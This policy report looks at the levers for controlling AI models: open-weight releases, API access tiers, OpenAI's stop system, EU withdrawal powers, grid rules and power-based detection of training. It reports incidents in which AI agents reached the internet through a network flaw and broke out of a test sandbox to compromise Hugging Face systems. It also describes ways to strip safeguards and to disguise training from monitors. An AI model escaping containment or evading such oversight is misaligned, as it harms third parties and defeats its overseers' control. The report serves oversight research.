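| A model twice as large as Kimi K2 | 2 trillion | 18 | 9 |

The last row allows for growth since 2025. Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, described DeepSeek V4, an open model from 2026, as "almost on the frontier". If the leading open models have one to two trillion parameters, running one takes 5 to 18 H200s, or one to three ordinary servers.

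That is too expensive for most individuals but affordable for a medium-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market in October and would hold even the two-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Smaller models need far less hardware. In 2026 Willison ran a model with 27 billion parameters on his laptop.

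Cloud providers therefore keep some control over people who can't buy such a server, and over companies that want to serve millions of users. But a provider would first have to know which model a tenant was running, and providers don't normally check. A tenant that lost its account could copy a terabyte of weights to another provider in under 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The November rule on remote access wouldn't help much either, because 18 H200s have only about 2 per cent of the computing power that triggers its licence requirement.

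### Licences, liability and websites

Most open models come with a licence that sets out what users may do. The Apache 2.0 licence on alpindale's copy of WizardLM-2 gives anyone irrevocable permission to use, change and redistribute the model. Microsoft would therefore have had a weak legal case for removing the copies, assuming its researchers had the authority to grant that licence.

Stricter licences are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one. Meta could say this was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off.

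The threat of a lawsuit works better before publication, when a developer that expects to pay for any harm can still withhold the weights. After publication, a court or regulator can punish the developer or make it stop distributing the model. The EU, for example, can order a model off its market, but that doesn't delete the copies people already have.

Websites such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page, which makes the model harder to find, but they can also decline to. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner sent Apple and Google non-binding notices reporting DeepSeek's app as illegal content, and neither company removed it, according to Christakis and Raj.

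### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training, with limited success. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) retested some of the leading methods and found that small changes to the test conditions could make them fail.

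Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still contained little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a question, and the tests don't show what would happen with much longer training or much larger models.

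Even a perfect filter covers only the dangers the developer thought of before training. If researchers discover a new one a year later, a hosted model's owner can block it for every user that day. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

### Why developers and users want open weights

Supporters of releasing weights value much of what worries regulators. A company with its own copy of a model can't be cut off from it overnight, the way Nayara Energy was cut off from its Microsoft email. A government that worries about depending on American or Chinese suppliers gets the same protection, which is part of the appeal of hosting DeepSeek's model in India.

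Supporters also argue that outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly. Vijil could test WizardLM-2 without asking Microsoft, and researchers with the weights can study how a model works internally, which an API rarely allows. Open weights also increase competition, because any host can offer the same model and customers can move to the cheapest host.

One more release often makes little difference when similar models are already available. BIS used much the same reasoning when it excluded closed models weaker than the best open one. But this reasoning applies again to each slightly stronger model, so a series of releases, each harmless compared with the last, could end with a model that nobody would have chosen to publish first.

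These benefits depend on the developer having no control over users' copies of the model. If a safeguard allowed the developer to switch off a criminal's copy, the developer could also switch off a hospital's.

### Staged release

A developer that is unsure can release a model in stages. It might start with a few outside testers, then open an API to the public, and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. It can go back a step at any point before it publishes the weights. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 by model size instead, publishing the weights of four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest. It couldn't recall a published version, but it could still hold back the next one.

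Suppose a tenth of new models have a serious flaw, and a few months of hosted use reveals 80 per cent of them. If developers published 100 models immediately, 10 would be flawed. If they waited and withheld the models with known flaws, they would publish 92, including 2 flawed ones. Waiting helps less with dangers that appear only after someone modifies the weights, because ordinary API customers can't do that. Developers have to test for these dangers themselves or let trusted outsiders do it under supervision.

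While a developer delays releasing a model's weights, users who need their own copy can't use the model, and a competitor may publish a similar one first, which would make the delay pointless. Even if the developer only hosts the model, competitors can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers.

Giving the weights only to approved researchers is nearly as hard to reverse as publishing them. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. If 1,000 people receive a copy and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent.

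## Access to models through an API

Customers who use a model through an API never have a copy of it, so they can't keep using it if the developer cuts them off. The developer can also see much more than a company that rents out chips or storage. Microsoft couldn't tell from its records what Unit 8200 was storing, but a company that runs a model has to process the text of every request, so its software can check each one before the model answers.

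### What a developer can control

The examples in this table come from OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work, and from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Control | Example |
|---|---|
| Verify users | OpenAI makes individuals prove their identity before it relaxes the safeguards for security work |
| Grant abilities in tiers | OpenAI offers its strongest cyber model only to organisations it has approved for that model |
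| Log and screen requests | Anthropic runs classifiers on API traffic to detect attempts to copy its models |
| Change how the model responds | From GPT-6.1 Terra on, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless an approved customer asks for looser ones |
| Suspend accounts | Anthropic bans fraudulent accounts |
| Block a country | Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
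| Withdraw a model | OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 |

A developer can also withdraw a model temporarily. In July 2026 OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used those failures to design new tests. The company later restored access with more monitoring.

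Investigating past misuse depends on what the developer has stored. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But some business customers have Zero Data Retention, which limits what OpenAI keeps of their requests and so what it can investigate later. These customers must set up a separate safety process before they can use OpenAI's strongest cyber model.

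### Restricted access to cyber models

Security staff often need the same information to fix a software flaw as a criminal needs to exploit it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in the highest cyber risk category of the company's safety policy. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

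OpenAI still sells Astra to ordinary customers, but with safeguards that make it refuse many security requests. Customers can apply for fewer refusals through two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red. At the end of November the tiers gave access to these models, among others:

| Model | Ordinary customer | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
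| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red is for organisations that also carry out authorised attacks, for example to test a client's security. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, and they need a physical security key as well as an identity check. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements or lose access.

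OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). An approved organisation can reach it through the API only from internet addresses on an agreed list, and only from projects where an administrator has turned on access. Someone who stole an employee's password would therefore still face several obstacles.

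OpenAI learns more from these checks about who a customer is than about what the customer is doing. Daybreak customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, but a request to break into a server can look the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This training should reduce accidents, but it is less useful against a researcher who lies about the limits.

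Some Daybreak models are also available through Amazon's cloud. Cutting off a customer there may require Amazon to act, and OpenAI may depend on Amazon to identify the customer.

### How quickly a developer can stop a model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers OpenAI's research jobs, such as training and testing, but not requests from ChatGPT users or API customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's wider set of safeguards.

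日本時事新聞 explains that the system stops jobs in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the infrastructure briefly stores the result of its last check that the job may continue. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. This is much like the renewable permission that Burga describes for chips, but here the permission lasts seconds instead of days or months.

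Thirty-five seconds gives one model little time to work, but the time adds up across a large group. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If that many agents kept working for 35 seconds after a halt order, they would do about 97 hours of work in total.

People also have to notice a problem and decide to act. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The timeline was:

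| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Monitoring software detected the behaviour | Within 15 minutes |
| A person began to review the alert | 3 minutes after detection |
| OpenAI stopped the job | About 2.5 hours later |

It's unclear how much of the 2.5 hours staff spent deciding what to do. Control Room can help staff carry out a decision faster, but a hesitant manager can still take hours to make one. For this reason, OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. After the September incident, it also paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

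OpenAI and Anthropic give no comparable figures for their public services in these documents. Blocking a known account should be quick, since the servers have to check each new request. Finding the account can take much longer. Planned model withdrawals are also slow. At the end of November, customers still had two months before OpenAI removed GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API.

Shutting down a model doesn't undo what it has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI could shut the models down, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the intrusion. The risk of such harm grows as developers give hosted models more freedom to act on other companies' computers.

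### Copying through fraudulent accounts

Some customers want a model's answers mainly for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but competitors can distill them too.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities:

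| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and using software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, using a computer and interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers and rewording politically sensitive questions |

That is an average of roughly 690 exchanges per account. A keen programmer could have as many, so an account with average use wouldn't attract attention. Many of the requests also looked harmless on their own. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods, sent requests at coordinated times, or repeatedly asked for the same narrow skill. A training run split over several cloud providers poses a similar problem, because each provider sees only an unremarkable part.

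Anthropic blocks commercial access from China, so these developers used proxy services that resell access. The services spread requests over many accounts, some on Anthropic's own API and others on cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

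Suppose a network opens 500 accounts a day and the developer bans 2.5 per cent of the network's accounts each day. The network will settle at 20,000 accounts, because 2.5 per cent of 20,000 is 500. In general:

accounts = new accounts per day ÷ share banned per day

If the developer gets twice as good at finding the network's accounts, their number will fall to 10,000. If stricter identity checks instead cut new accounts from 500 to 50 a day, it will fall to 2,000. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and strengthened checks on the educational, security research and start-up programmes that fraudsters used most.

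Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with all three developers, supports export controls and argues that copying partly explains their progress. It says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its figures are good evidence that resold access is a substantial business, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges improved anyone's model.

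#### Who a country block keeps out

A country block probably works better against uses that need uninterrupted access. A Chinese bank would take a serious risk by running its customer service on accounts that could be shut down at any time. But a developer collecting training data can tolerate interruptions, because it needs each account only briefly and keeps everything the account has produced.

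Anthropic also applies its block to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS's November rule on renting chips uses a similar test, but Anthropic's policy is voluntary and reversible. A block by one developer also sends customers to other developers unless they all adopt the same policy.

### Answers can't be taken back

An API is a continuing lever over the use of a model, but the provider can't take back answers it has already sent. If Anthropic closes a customer's account, the customer can't ask Claude anything else but still has the answers it collected. It can later train another model on them, and if it publishes that model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

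A developer may have little time to stop another company from copying its model, as MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude shows. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A ban a week later would have stopped further copying, but MiniMax would have kept a week of answers from the new model.

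If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, they will still know about the flaw after their account is suspended, so someone has to fix it. Software can be repaired, but instructions for making a weapon may stay useful for decades. For the most dangerous requests, checking the request before the model answers is therefore much more useful than being able to suspend the customer afterwards.

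Anthropic is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training models without making them worse for ordinary customers. That will be difficult, because a clear explanation of how to solve a problem helps both students and models in training.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

As with cloud providers, a developer's controls help a regulator only if the law lets the regulator order their use. The EU's AI Act does. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to:

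- comply with its duties under the Act, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products built on models. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new users, while recall takes it back, puts it out of service or disables it for those who already have it. If the same distinction applies to models, withdrawal is like refusing the next sale, and recall revokes what users already have. The difference matters less with an API, because refusing a user's next request ends their use of the model.

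The Commission first has to decide whether it needs such a measure. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may offer to fix the problem. The Commission cannot switch the model off itself. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that if a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

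#### Use since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines took effect, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but didn't delay these powers.

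The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, asked about OpenAI's incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December there was no public sign that it had ordered a recall.

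The AI Office may struggle to build a case quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It has to cover risks as different as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, for models from several developers that release new versions every few months.

#### Models that never reach the market

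Article 93 is best suited to a model that European customers use through an API, because the provider can cut off their access without collecting any copies. A few determined users could still reach the model through proxy services, as Chinese developers have done with Claude, but most European businesses would probably stop using a model that the Commission had recalled.

The Commission has less power over models that developers use only internally. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Taking it off the European market would have had no effect, because it was never on sale there. The Commission might be able to require better safeguards if the Act covers such a model and the Commission knows it exists.

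### What US agencies can order

No US agency appears to have a general power like Article 93. The Treasury's sanctions cover access to models as well as cloud services, but they only let the government block particular customers, not withdraw a dangerous model from everyone.

Companies' own policies provide some of the missing oversight. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches the highest risk category until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Fortune (2026) points out that this promise is voluntary in the US, whereas the EU AI Act requires developers of frontier models to have such a policy.

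California goes further than the federal government. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state seek fines if they don't. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model with a "high" cyber risk rating. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. A fine doesn't withdraw a model that has already been released, though it may make the developer more careful with its next one.

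#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The White House set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no agreed standards to check against in their first month.

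An auditor can tell a company that it isn't keeping its promises, but can't make the company suspend a customer or withdraw a model. The audits' usefulness to a regulator will depend on whether officials see the full results. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor could look for a lenient one, though the minimum standards may limit this.

#### Proposed powers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes making oversight of frontier developers a legal requirement. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

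| | EU AI Act | White House accord | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Voluntary | Not law |
| Who examines the developer | AI Office | Auditors the developer hires | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block training | Not listed in Article 93 | No | Yes |
| Power to withdraw a model in use | Yes, in the EU | No | Not one of the main measures |

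Amodei's measures apply mostly before a model reaches customers, so, unlike a market withdrawal, they could cover an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face incident. But a model can pass every test and turn out to be dangerous a year later, so a US law would also need a power like the one in Article 93.

Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to set security requirements for developers and for services that host models. Including hosts would matter most for open-weight models.

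### A few companies decide who gets access

Having few suppliers makes access to models easier to control, but it gives those suppliers a great deal of power. OpenAI decides who can use its strongest cyber models, and warns in its Daybreak guide that no contract or purchase guarantees access. Among other criteria, it considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This criterion probably favours large, established companies over unknown researchers who may be just as honest.

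OpenAI also sells security products under the Daybreak name, so it might have to decide whether to give a competing security company its best model. There is no evidence that it has misused this position, but a rejected competitor would have good reason to wonder whether it had. The Daybreak guide tells customers with problems to contact OpenAI's support staff and mentions no independent appeal.

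Legal powers could limit such arbitrary decisions, since a regulator normally has to give reasons and a court can overrule it. For example, a provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts. However, a government that can order developers to cut off customers could also use that power against political opponents, or against foreign companies in a trade dispute. New rules may also favour large developers. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

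This criticism applies more to some of Amodei's measures than to others. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lengthy tests more easily than a start-up, but a power to block the riskiest training would mainly affect the largest developers, including Anthropic.

### Users who depend on a model

An organisation that relies on a model through an API can lose access through no fault of its own. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and the Commission recalls that model over cyber risks, the hospital can no longer use it to produce summaries. Suspending hackers' accounts, or blocking only dangerous requests, would let the hospital keep using the model.

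Even a narrow measure can affect innocent customers. If a developer with a million business accounts wrongly suspends one in a thousand each year, 1,000 businesses lose access. A developer under pressure from a regulator may accept more such mistakes, because it could be fined for missing a criminal but would only face a complaint for banning an honest customer.

Advance notice of a model's withdrawal helps users prepare, but it also gives a dangerous user time to finish what they are doing. OpenAI can easily give customers months to move off GPT-5.5-Cyber because it is replacing an old model with newer ones. In an emergency, a developer could withdraw a dangerous model without notice and immediately move harmless customers to an older one. This would work only for customers who had already tested their software with the older model.

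### Checking the company's account

A regulator learns of most misuse of a hosted model only if the developer reports it. The developer has the logs, chooses what to monitor for and may lose customers if it reports a failure. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, Yicai reports.

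OpenAI has publicly disclosed several such failures, including the September one. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, but if staff disagree, OpenAI's safety advisory group decides. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote separate reports on the Hugging Face incident. Outside investigations like these are harder to dismiss than a company's own account, but investigators still need the company's cooperation to see its records.

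In the EU, members of the public and companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office, and people who work with AI providers can report violations confidentially. A report from an engineer who knows that a company has deleted embarrassing logs may be more useful to the AI Office than another formal request for documents.

Regulators can also check some things themselves by opening ordinary accounts. If the Commission ordered a developer to block a type of request, the Commission's staff could send such requests and see what came back. They could do this from several countries and repeat it every week, which is much easier than inspecting a data centre abroad. But test accounts show only how the public service behaves, not what the company's staff do with an unreleased model or whether an important customer gets a version with fewer safeguards.

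## Electricity supply and grid connections

Google and Meta run their own data centres, so no cloud provider can cut them off there, but both companies need a continuous supply of electricity. A utility can stop a data centre by opening a switch at a substation, regardless of who owns the chips or which model they run. But electricity regulators write their rules to keep the grid working, and those rules give them little authority over how customers use the power.

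### How a large data centre gets connected

A developer usually goes through five steps, some of them at the same time:

1. It asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size.
2. The utility or the regional grid operator studies whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load, and what upgrades they need.
3. The developer and the utility sign a connection agreement.
4. The developer signs a contract to buy the electricity, often for many years.
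5. If it wants turbines or backup generators on the site, it applies to an environmental agency for permits.

| Step | Settled once | Continues while the site runs |
|---|---|---|
| Request and study | Whether the grid can serve the site | Nothing, unless the site asks for more power |
| Connection agreement | Size of the connection, who pays for upgrades | Limits on use, data the site must report, terms for interrupting supply |
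| Supply contract | Price and length | Deliveries and payments |
| Permits for generators | Whether the site may build them | Emissions limits, record keeping, renewals |

Refusing a grid connection at the study stage can keep a data centre from opening, much as refusing an export licence keeps a chip from leaving the country. Once the data centre is connected, the main continuing power is the right to interrupt its supply. A utility can normally do this if a customer doesn't pay or its equipment endangers the grid, and large users increasingly have to accept interruptions in emergencies too.

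### Texas Senate Bill 6

Most of Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates and the state's Public Utility Commission oversees. In June 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) set new rules for large electricity users. Its standards for connecting to the grid apply when a new or expanded connection would bring a site's total load above 75 megawatts, though the commission can set a lower threshold. The standards also apply to whoever takes over the site later.

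An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and show that it controls the land. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could make it change or withdraw this one. These requirements should discourage speculative applications. Through them, officials also learn about a very large data centre before it has any chips.

For most users that connect at high voltage after 31 December 2025, the utility needs a way to reduce their load in an emergency. It must install any necessary equipment before the site connects. The law provides for three kinds of interruption:

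| Interruption | Emergency required | Notice | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cut | Power is so short that ERCOT has ordered utilities to cut customers off | No minimum, but the utility consults the customer where feasible | Accept it |
| Backup order | ERCOT has used nearly all the help it can buy on the market | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come | Run its own generators or reduce its load |
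| Paid reduction | ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours | Choose whether to join the scheme |

The backup order applies to large users whose generators can cover at least half their site's demand. Such a site can keep all its chips running if its generators are big enough. The law firm McGuireWoods advises large users to consider the higher risk of interruptions when planning backup power, so the law may lead some to buy more generators.

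Texas has therefore required much of the equipment that an AI regulator would want, but only for use in a power shortage. If a company broke an AI rule when electricity was plentiful, ERCOT would have no grounds under these provisions to interrupt its supply.

### The federal orders of June 2026

Elsewhere in the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. On 23 October 2025 the energy secretary directed it to consider national rules for connecting large users, which FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* generally defines as those above 20 megawatts.

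On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates instead of writing a national rule. It gave each operator 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose changes. The six operators' regions account for nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand (Wilson and Li 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*).

One order went to PJM, the grid operator for an area from New Jersey to Illinois. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggested treating new users of 50 megawatts or more as a separate category and completing their studies within 60 to 90 days. FERC was also concerned that PJM's rules didn't require large users to supply hourly forecasts and live data, or to let PJM disconnect them remotely when the grid was at risk.

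On 9 October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large users, which included reducing power to those without matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM's would study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These were still proposals in early December. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that FERC would dictate the solutions itself if the operators fell short (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

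### Ireland's connection policy

Data centres used 5 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 21 per cent in 2023, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* by the CRU, Ireland's utilities regulator. As demand grew, the CRU told grid companies in November 2021 to offer a data centre a connection only if the connection suited the needs of the electricity system. The law firm William Fry calls the result a de facto moratorium in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

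A new policy followed in December 2025. Its criteria for data centres above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) include new generation on or near the site that can run on demand, and enough new renewable generation to match at least 80 per cent of the site's annual use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). A data centre has six years after it first receives power to meet the renewable requirement in full (Matheson, 2026), so the regulator keeps some leverage well after connection.

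The requirement for on-demand generation may weaken a different kind of leverage, because a data centre with its own power station is harder for an AI regulator to switch off. Matheson's *Proposed Decision on Data Centre Connections* (2025) explains that the CRU's draft had offered the requirement as a replacement for mandatory cuts in demand, which makes sense for a country short of electricity.

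### How many chips can 100 megawatts run?

The power a site uses limits how many chips it can be running:

chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, or 1.05 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers holds 72 newer Blackwell chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip. If cooling and electrical losses add 20 per cent, a 100-megawatt site can run about 79,000 H100s or 50,000 Blackwell chips.

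These figures are rough. If each server drew its official rating of 10.2 kilowatts, the same site could run only 65,000 H100s. The size of a connection is also a poor guide to how many chips a site has today, because many data centres start well below their eventual load.

The next table applies the Blackwell figure to the thresholds in the electricity rules and in the November 2026 rule on renting chips. The last column again assumes 40 per cent utilisation.

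| Rule | Threshold | Blackwell chips | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on renting chips | 12 million TPP | 300, using about 0.6 megawatts | 10 years |
| Ireland | 10 megavolt-amperes | 5,000 | 7 to 8 months |
| FERC's suggestion | 50 megawatts | 25,000 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Texas | 75 megawatts | 37,500 | 1 month |

Electricity rules would identify most single sites that could train a frontier model quickly, but would miss the much smaller clusters that can run a finished model or adapt it to a dangerous use.

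A site's meter also doesn't show who is using the chips, which model they are running or why. The utility's customer may be a landlord with hundreds of tenants, in which case the utility sees only their combined electricity use. A cloud provider can at least break the total down by customer.

### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings can give clues about what kind of computing a data center is doing. In hourly data, training draws power like a large, steady factory, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), whereas the power used to answer customers' requests varies with demand. But a steady load could also come from ordinary scientific computing.

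More frequent power readings can help detect AI training. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange their results about once a second. Their power use drops by around 30 per cent during each exchange. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed software that tracks this pattern even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

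The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Detection fell to 33 per cent with one reading a second, so a billing meter that records every 15 minutes would be far too slow. Grid operators may install suitable instruments for other reasons. FERC suggested that PJM might need phasor measurement units, which typically report dozens of times a second, to monitor sudden changes in large users' demand.

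A day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per period, a site that did no training would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings into a single test for each run, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent a day.

Of eight ways tested to hide the rhythm, the most effective was to vary the amount of work between exchanges, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still detected 87 per cent of the training runs disguised this way. The method also meant that a small test model needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same quality.

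All the power readings in this study came from a simulation, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of requests, may draw power in a rhythm similar to that of training. A battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth the rhythm completely. An inspector could then meter the battery, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

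Data centres have an innocent reason to install such batteries. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 made a site's power use jump by tens of megawatts. Grid operators want to reduce these jumps, which can disturb the supply to other users. A rule requiring data centres to smooth out their power use could therefore make training harder to detect.

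Measuring closer to the chip doesn't remove the risk of false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp reported 97 per cent accuracy with a probe on a single H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reconstructed their method and reached 91 per cent on the same recordings. On new recordings, the version designed to resist disguises mistook every sample of one legitimate task, reading in users' prompts, for training. Differences in how the two teams filtered their recordings may explain part of this.

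#### Why energy is a poor measure of computing

A regulator might hope to add up a site's electricity use and work out how many operations its chips performed. The difficulty is that an operation can use more or less energy, depending on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. If a company declares C operations, the hidden work that could fit within the same energy use is at most roughly:

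C × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a declared operation can legitimately use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. A company that runs its declared work at 1 unit per operation can use another 0.5 units on hidden work and stay within that range. If the hidden work uses a simpler number format that needs 0.5 units per operation, the company can perform one hidden operation for every declared one, provided the chips have enough spare time.

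Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured these ranges on Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, meter readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the most the chips could have done in the declared format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work and need far more cooperation than reading a meter.

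### Cutting the power to enforce an AI rule

No regulator is publicly known to have used a data centre's electricity supply to enforce an AI rule. Researchers have mainly proposed power as a source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart include power patterns among the ways to verify an international agreement on AI. Kimpson and colleagues want inspectors to install meters that the operator can't control, though the inspectors would still need someone else to cut the supply.

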